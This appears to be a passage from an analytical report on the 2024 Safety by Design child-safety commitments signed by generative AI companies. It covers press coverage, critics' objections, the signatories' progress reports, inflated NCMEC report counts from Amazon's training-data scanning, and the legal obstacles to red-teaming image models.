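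404 Media was more sceptical, with the headline *Tech Companies Promise to Try to Do Something*. TechTarget's *Vendors struggle to prevent GenAI use in child sexual abuse* was the most searching report. It appeared after US authorities arrested a Wisconsin man on 17 May. Prosecutors accused him of making thousands of sexually explicit pictures of young children with an image generator, which TechTarget identified as Stable Diffusion. The arrest does not show that the pledge had failed, because it came less than four weeks after the announcement and Stability AI had released versions of the model long before it signed.

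Some of the reports misdescribed the agreement:

- **The number of signatories.** TechTarget counts eleven, because it includes Teleperformance, despite that company's narrower promise. It also calls the companies signatories "to the white paper", which confuses those that signed the principles with those that wrote the paper.
- **The advice on training data.** Engadget says that the paper asks companies to avoid datasets containing adult sexual content "altogether". The paper makes that demand only for models designed to make people look younger. The Daily Beast's *Tech Giants Promise to Crack Down on AI-Generated Child Porn* errs in the other direction. It mentions only datasets that might contain explicit images of children, and so misses the point about combining innocent pictures with adult ones.
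- **The strength of the promise.** According to Engadget, the companies promised "to stop" their tools from generating and spreading abuse material. The principles commit them to test, remove and report, and no company guaranteed a result.

Portnoff's remarks may have encouraged the last of these errors. She told TechTarget that the goal was for models to be "not capable" of producing abuse material, then said in her next sentence that the measures would make them "less capable". Thorn's press release also uses "less capable", which matches the weaker standard for red teaming in the April text.

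The publicity also made one of the paper's weakest claims, the link between engaging with such material and contact offending, sound more certain. At Thorn's online discussion two days after the announcement, Portnoff said that people familiar with the research "know that there is a link". By 7 May, Project Liberty's *Lip service or tipping point?* (2024) told readers that more engagement with the material meant a greater risk of future offences, although the evidence had not changed since the announcement.

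### Objections and replies

Much of the early criticism came from people who supported the project. Project Liberty campaigns for a better-governed internet, and both Thorn and All Tech Is Human belong to its alliance. Its newsletter still warned of "a wide chasm between pledging to do something and actually doing it". It argued that the problem would probably require federal regulation as well, and that open datasets with no central authority would be hard to clean up. Polgar replied in the same newsletter that reducing AI-generated abuse material was "hard but it is not impossible", which did not address doubts about whether the companies would keep their pledges.

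Matt Soeth of All Tech Is Human, who had worked in trust and safety at TikTok, gave a better reason to expect some effect. He said in Thorn's discussion that safety staff often learn of a new feature just before engineers launch it. With the principles, they could point to written guidelines and to other companies that followed them. The claim is modest, but it fits how large companies work and does not depend on outsiders enforcing the pledge.

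Elizabeth Jeglic, a psychologist at John Jay College who studies the prevention of sexual violence, told TechTarget that it was "great" to see the companies acting early and together, but asked, "how do you measure effectiveness?" Counting reports of AI-generated material would not answer this, since the totals depend on how hard companies look. A company could instead publish how often its model produced prohibited content in a standard test before and after a change, but the principles do not require this.

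At Thorn's launch discussion, Ella Irwin of Stability AI said that offenders were complaining online that each new model was harder to misuse. If so, the safeguards were having some effect. But Irwin gave no figures, and a frustrated offender could go back to an older model. Irwin also said that a young company like Stability AI had little data on how offenders behaved and was relying on conversations with police forces to find out. This lack of data made progress hard to measure.

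David Thiel, who had reviewed the paper before publication, raised two technical difficulties with TechTarget. One was that creating images of child sexual abuse is illegal in the United States, so developers cannot test a model by asking it to make them. Testers have to use substitutes such as written descriptions. Thiel said that in his team's research, generative AI was good at describing violent imagery but "not so great" with explicit content. The principles acknowledge the problem by asking for tests "within the bounds of law". In its launch statement, Microsoft also called for changes that would give companies a legal framework for red teaming. Until legislators made such changes, the promised tests could not directly check the most important thing, whether a model would produce such images.

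Thiel also complained that the industry was "very far behind" on provenance. Companies had released most of their models with little thought for how anyone would identify the output, and Thiel called the excuse that they lacked the resources "nonsense". He said "we'd be in a much better place" if they had put as much research into detection as into generation.

Engadget noted that people can easily remove watermarks and similar labels. This weakens the case for watermarks more than it weakens Thiel's argument, because research into detection could also produce tools that recognise artificial images without a label. Such tools would be more useful against offenders who run a model privately and have a strong motive to remove its labels. Thiel was "at least somewhat optimistic" that developers would apply the principles better to future models, especially those that generate video.

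The Daily Beast, summarising the Wall Street Journal, reported an industry concern that sweeping safeguards could hinder innovation or make models less useful. Chelsea Carlson of OpenAI said in Thorn's discussion that the companies were showing they could protect children and still innovate, though at that stage they had only said they could. Some measures, such as removing all pictures of children from training data, do make models less useful, but others, such as deleting known abuse images, have a much smaller effect.

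Portnoff told TechTarget that Thorn was not an independent third-party auditor and that such auditing was "incredibly important". She distinguished between making a commitment, showing progress on it, and having an independent party assess that progress. The launch provided only for the first two. For the third, she said Thorn would talk to standards bodies such as the IEEE and NIST, which might take on the auditing. Both are better known for writing standards than for inspecting companies, so someone else would still have to test the models against any standard they wrote.

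## What the companies have reported since, and what outsiders could check

By October 2025 every signatory had published some account of its progress, so the companies broadly kept their one procedural promise from the launch. But each company chose what to disclose, Thorn did not audit the disclosures, and very few of the figures can be compared across companies.

### The progress reports

Thorn and All Tech Is Human had recommended that every company report quarterly, as Portnoff noted in the third round of updates. Civitai and Metaphysic agreed, as did Invoke when it joined in July 2024. The other eight companies promised annual reports.

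Civitai and Metaphysic first reported in July 2024, Invoke followed in October, and all three reported again in January 2025. Thorn (2025) expected reports from the other eight companies in April. These appeared six months late, on 21 October, in *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), an annual report on all eleven companies. Thorn (2025) then moved everyone to an annual schedule, "for all companies who choose to participate", although at the launch it had said that every company had agreed to report. The second year ended in April 2026, but in May Thorn's page still listed only the first annual report.

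For that report, a company could answer Thorn's survey, link to its own document, or do both. Companies that answered the survey could also let Thorn analyse the gap between what they had promised and what they said they had done.

| Company | What the annual report contains | Thorn's gap analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft, Stability AI | A link to the company's own document | No |
| Anthropic, Google | Survey answers and a link | No |
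| Meta, OpenAI | Survey answers | No |
| Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic, Mistral AI | Survey answers | Yes |

The four companies that accepted the analysis were all much smaller than Google or Meta. The annual report therefore describes Civitai's failings in far more detail than those of any large company. This is partly because Civitai was willing to have them listed.

The eight companies that took the survey addressed all nine principles, some of them very briefly. OpenAI covered its training data in one sentence. When asked how it encouraged developers to take responsibility for child safety, it described working closely with its own product team. Anthropic was more candid, reporting that a year after signing, it was still setting up the tools to check its training data against lists of known CSAM.

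Thorn's analysis found that some gaps had barely narrowed. In July 2024 Civitai was not assessing other developers' models before hosting them, and it still wasn't in April 2025. It also had not added a child safety section to its model pages or started checking uploads against outside lists of known CSAM. Metaphysic reported no new progress in October 2024, while it was raising money, or in January 2025. It had run two red-teaming trials but had not made red teaming routine. Mistral AI had not found out what safeguards its outside image-generation supplier used.

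The hosting gap is the most serious of these because Civitai's main business is distributing models. Civitai said nobody had yet built technology to assess models automatically at that scale, and Thorn's researchers later confirmed this. Civitai relied instead on user reports and on checks of each model's description and sample images, which identify a harmful model only after people have had a chance to download it. By April 2025, it had removed 282 models that could produce abuse material and had let 15 of them return with safeguards.

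### What the figures measure

Civitai and Invoke both counted the requests for abuse material that their systems caught. Invoke detected 3,302 and reported all of them to NCMEC. Civitai detected 338,292, but its checks of what its hosted models produced led to 191 reports, because it reported only when a human reviewer confirmed that a model had produced an abuse image.

Detection methods also affect how a single company's counts change over time. Invoke had caught 73 such requests by October 2024 and 2,822 by January 2025. Between the two reports, it replaced an outside monitoring service with its own system, which probably explains much of the increase.

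In October 2024, Civitai's total for blocked attempts to upload models optimised for making abuse material was "over 400". The annual report gives 380 for the whole period since Civitai joined, but a cumulative total should not fall. Either one figure is wrong or Civitai changed what it was counting, and an auditor would have asked which explanation was correct.

The closest thing to a common measure is the number of known abuse images that people uploaded to AI products. Google reported more than 600 in 2024, Anthropic reported 859 in roughly its first year as a signatory, and Mistral AI reported none. These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many uploads each company scanned. Mistral AI had stopped using Thorn's service for recognising known images, so its zero may reflect weaker detection. OpenAI and Meta gave no such figures in the survey.

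Google came closest to publishing a measure of its models' safety. It wrote over 19,000 test prompts and evaluated more than 700,000 responses from its models in 2024. But it did not say how many responses failed, so readers cannot judge whether the models were getting safer.

Thorn's summary of the year, *Safety by Design* (2025), concluded that the approach "is effective" when companies apply it rigorously, citing hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts and hundreds of removed models. These are good reasons to think the safeguards did something, but a count of blocked attempts leaves out the attempts that succeeded. Thorn's list of lessons is more persuasive because it is less flattering. For example, general filters for adult content miss some CSAM, and almost no openly released models mark their output as artificial.

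### Invoke's block list and Stability AI's reports

Invoke makes software for running image models that other people have built. At the July 2024 conference panel, Devon Hopkins described how Invoke blocked models known to produce abuse material, according to Thorn's transcript. Thorn keeps a list of hashes for such models. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and identical files give identical codes. When someone tries to load a model, Invoke's software checks the model's hash against the list. If the hash is listed, the software blocks the model and directs the user to a self-help programme for people worried about their sexual interest in children. The check runs both in Invoke's online service and in the free version that people install on their own computers.

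By April 2025 Invoke's online service had blocked no models. Offenders may have avoided a commercial service where the company could see what they were doing. Invoke collected no data from the free version, where a block was more likely to matter. The method also recognises only exact copies, so a slightly altered model gets through.

The survey also contradicted part of Invoke's original pledge. Invoke (2024) listed nine measures it had "already implemented", including detecting abusive content in users' inputs and the models' outputs. But Portnoff and Simpson, whose report covers the period to April 2025, listed detection in output images as not yet done. In 2024 Invoke monitored written requests, which is useful but much narrower.

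Stability AI went further than the nine principles and committed to 20 specific measures. These included keeping depictions of children separate from adult sexual content in its training data and working with police forces, where possible, to test its models legally. It published the first of its promised transparency reports in 2025. Thorn's annual report links to the report but doesn't summarise or assess it. An outside assessment would have been most valuable for Stability AI, because its earlier models were the most common on offender forums.

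### Changes among the signatories

Invoke was the only company to join after the launch, and the list still stood at eleven in May 2026. Two of the original ten changed considerably in 2025. In February, Brahma, an AI company belonging to the visual-effects group DNEG, bought Metaphysic. In May, payment companies, which could cut off Civitai's income, pressured it into banning models and images depicting real people. That ban probably did more to protect identifiable children than several of the measures Civitai had promised Thorn.

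### Amazon and the surge in reports to NCMEC

AI-related reports to NCMEC rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to its *Generative AI (GAI)*. About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon and did not involve AI-generated images.

In July 2025 the New York Times published NCMEC's count for the first half of the year, 485,000 reports, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them. Six months later a Bloomberg investigation, republished by The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), found that Amazon had been scanning training material gathered from the public web before using it. Amazon had compared the files with hashes of known abuse images, and none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

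Pfefferkorn explained in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, on the day Bloomberg published, that the confusion arose partly from NCMEC's reporting form. The form has a single "Generative AI" box, which companies tick for a new AI-made image, a written request for one, or an old photograph found in training data. At least 78 per cent of the half-year total therefore involved no AI-generated CSAM.

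Amazon later had people review all 1,098,047 of its training-data reports for 2025 and found that 99.6 per cent did not involve CSAM of any kind. It confirmed 4,376 and withdrew the rest. Nearly three-quarters of NCMEC's 1.5 million AI-related reports were therefore false positives, although NCMEC's published total still includes them.

Amazon had set its scanner to accept loose matches so that it would miss as little CSAM as possible. This makes sense for cleaning training data, because a developer loses almost nothing by wrongly deleting a harmless picture. But Amazon also sent every match to NCMEC without review, although the first principle commits companies to report "confirmed" CSAM. The reports did not include the file, its hash or any indication of where Amazon had found it. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that nobody could do anything with them.

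Amazon and NCMEC blamed each other. Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would not contain enough to act on, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false positives only about a week before the Bloomberg article. Both accounts can be true, since Amazon's warning was about missing details, not false positives. Amazon has since given NCMEC web addresses for the confirmed material, and NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* describes significant improvements in Amazon's reporting in early 2026.

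NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) divides the remaining reports into six groups:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025, excluding Amazon AI Services |
|---|---|
| Using an AI tool on an abuse file, with no written prompt | 145,000+ |
| A link to AI, but too little information to say what | 133,000+ |
| Trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a written prompt | 30,000+ |
| CSAM found in training data | 12,000+ |
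| Generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Other uses, such as abusive chat | 3,000+ |

These add up to about 330,000, but subtracting Amazon's reports from the total leaves 400,000. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) uses the higher figure and warns that many of the reports do not establish what part AI played. The training-data row is also puzzling, because an NCMEC official told Bloomberg in January that companies other than Amazon made only "a handful" of such reports.

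Even excluding Amazon's reports, the number of reports rose several-fold in a year. Some of that increase must reflect more abuse of AI tools, but wider scanning also contributed. OpenAI, which checks uploads with both Thorn's detection software and its own, sent about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025. A company that scanned nothing would have reported far less, no matter how badly people misused its products.

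Poor labelling, by contrast, makes the count too low. NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025. The companies that submitted the files had labelled only about 11,000 of them as AI-generated, although the form has included that option since October 2023. The paper recommended using the label, and several signatories told Thorn that they did.

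### What outsiders found

NCMEC's data provide one of the few independent checks on what a signatory said. Invoke told Thorn that its staff made sure their reports of AI-generated CSAM included all the correct details. But NCMEC named Invoke and Amazon's AI division among twelve companies whose 2025 reports mostly lacked enough information to determine where the offence happened. Invoke may have been referring to the AI label rather than the location, but police can do little with a report they can't assign to a jurisdiction.

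X.AI, another company on NCMEC's list, never signed the principles. In January 2026 regulators in several countries began investigating its chatbot, Grok, after users of the social network X used it to make sexualised images from photographs of real people, including children. The principles on testing models and safeguarding products were meant to prevent this kind of misuse. The case shows how much harm one large company outside the agreement could allow, though it does not prove that signing would have prevented it.

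The IWF counts what its own analysts find, so companies' reporting habits affect its figures less. IWF (2026) found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the totals as 6,310 and 4,512, respectively. These numbers suggest the commitments had not reversed the overall trend. They cannot show whether the signatories' newer models were responsible, because offenders can keep using old models or turn to companies that never signed.

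### Why outsiders can test so little

The obvious way to check a company's safeguards is to try to defeat them. For images, the US legal ban that David Thiel pointed out in 2024 is an obstacle. Meta told Thorn that the ban covers even attempts to test a safety system. Outside researchers face the same ban and know less about how the products work.

*Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, a 2026 paper by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues from Thorn and Carnegie Mellon University, sets out 15 open research problems that follow largely from these restrictions. Researchers cannot share a standard set of abuse images to test detectors on, so no public benchmark exists. To find out what a model was trained on, researchers usually prompt it to reproduce the material, which in this case would be a crime. Reviewing the material can also traumatise the people who do it.

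Testers can instead send a text model requests like those an offender might write and record how often it refuses, as Google does with its 19,000 prompts. For image models, researchers can use harmless stand-ins. To test whether imperfect cleaning of training data is good enough, for instance, they could remove most pictures of an ordinary object from the data and see whether a model trained on the rest can still draw it. Kale and colleagues recommend such tests with proxy data, as well as methods that examine a model without producing images.

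Substitutes are limited because offenders may not behave like testers. Invented prompts can miss the wording that offenders use, and a fixed test goes out of date as they change tactics. A stand-in object may also be easier or harder to remove from a model than abuse material. Kale and colleagues add that companies may have little incentive to give auditors the access they need. A change in the law would not solve that problem unless it also required companies to cooperate.

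In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, legally test whether models can generate child sexual abuse material. In the United States, Portnoff's 2025 conference slides for Thorn still listed "legal ambiguity" over red teaming among the main obstacles to assessing image and video models.

### Later texts built on the principles

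The White House commitments of September 2024 borrowed the principles' language on testing and also included Common Crawl, which had not signed Thorn's text. Common Crawl supplies much of the web data that developers train on. It promised only to source its data responsibly, but its inclusion was still useful because problems in a shared collection reach every developer who uses it.

Thorn has put more effort into technical standards, which it hopes outside auditors can use to check companies. In September 2025, the engineering body IEEE sent the draft of project 3462 to ballot as a "recommended practice", its term for a document that advises companies on what they should do but sets no mandatory requirements. Thorn also advised NIST on a report about reducing the risks of synthetic content. That December, Thorn (2025) announced a protocol it had written with the UK AI Security Institute.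 The protocol adds new practices to the original mitigations and is for companies that host models as well as those that develop them.

The European Union's code of practice for AI developers has the closest connection to binding law. Thorn was one of several groups that contributed to the code, and says it helped secure a requirement that companies document how they remove CSAM from training data. Mistral AI, a signatory to the 2024 commitments, told Thorn it was waiting for the final details of the EU's AI Act before adding a child safety section to its model cards, a step the principles had asked for in April 2024.
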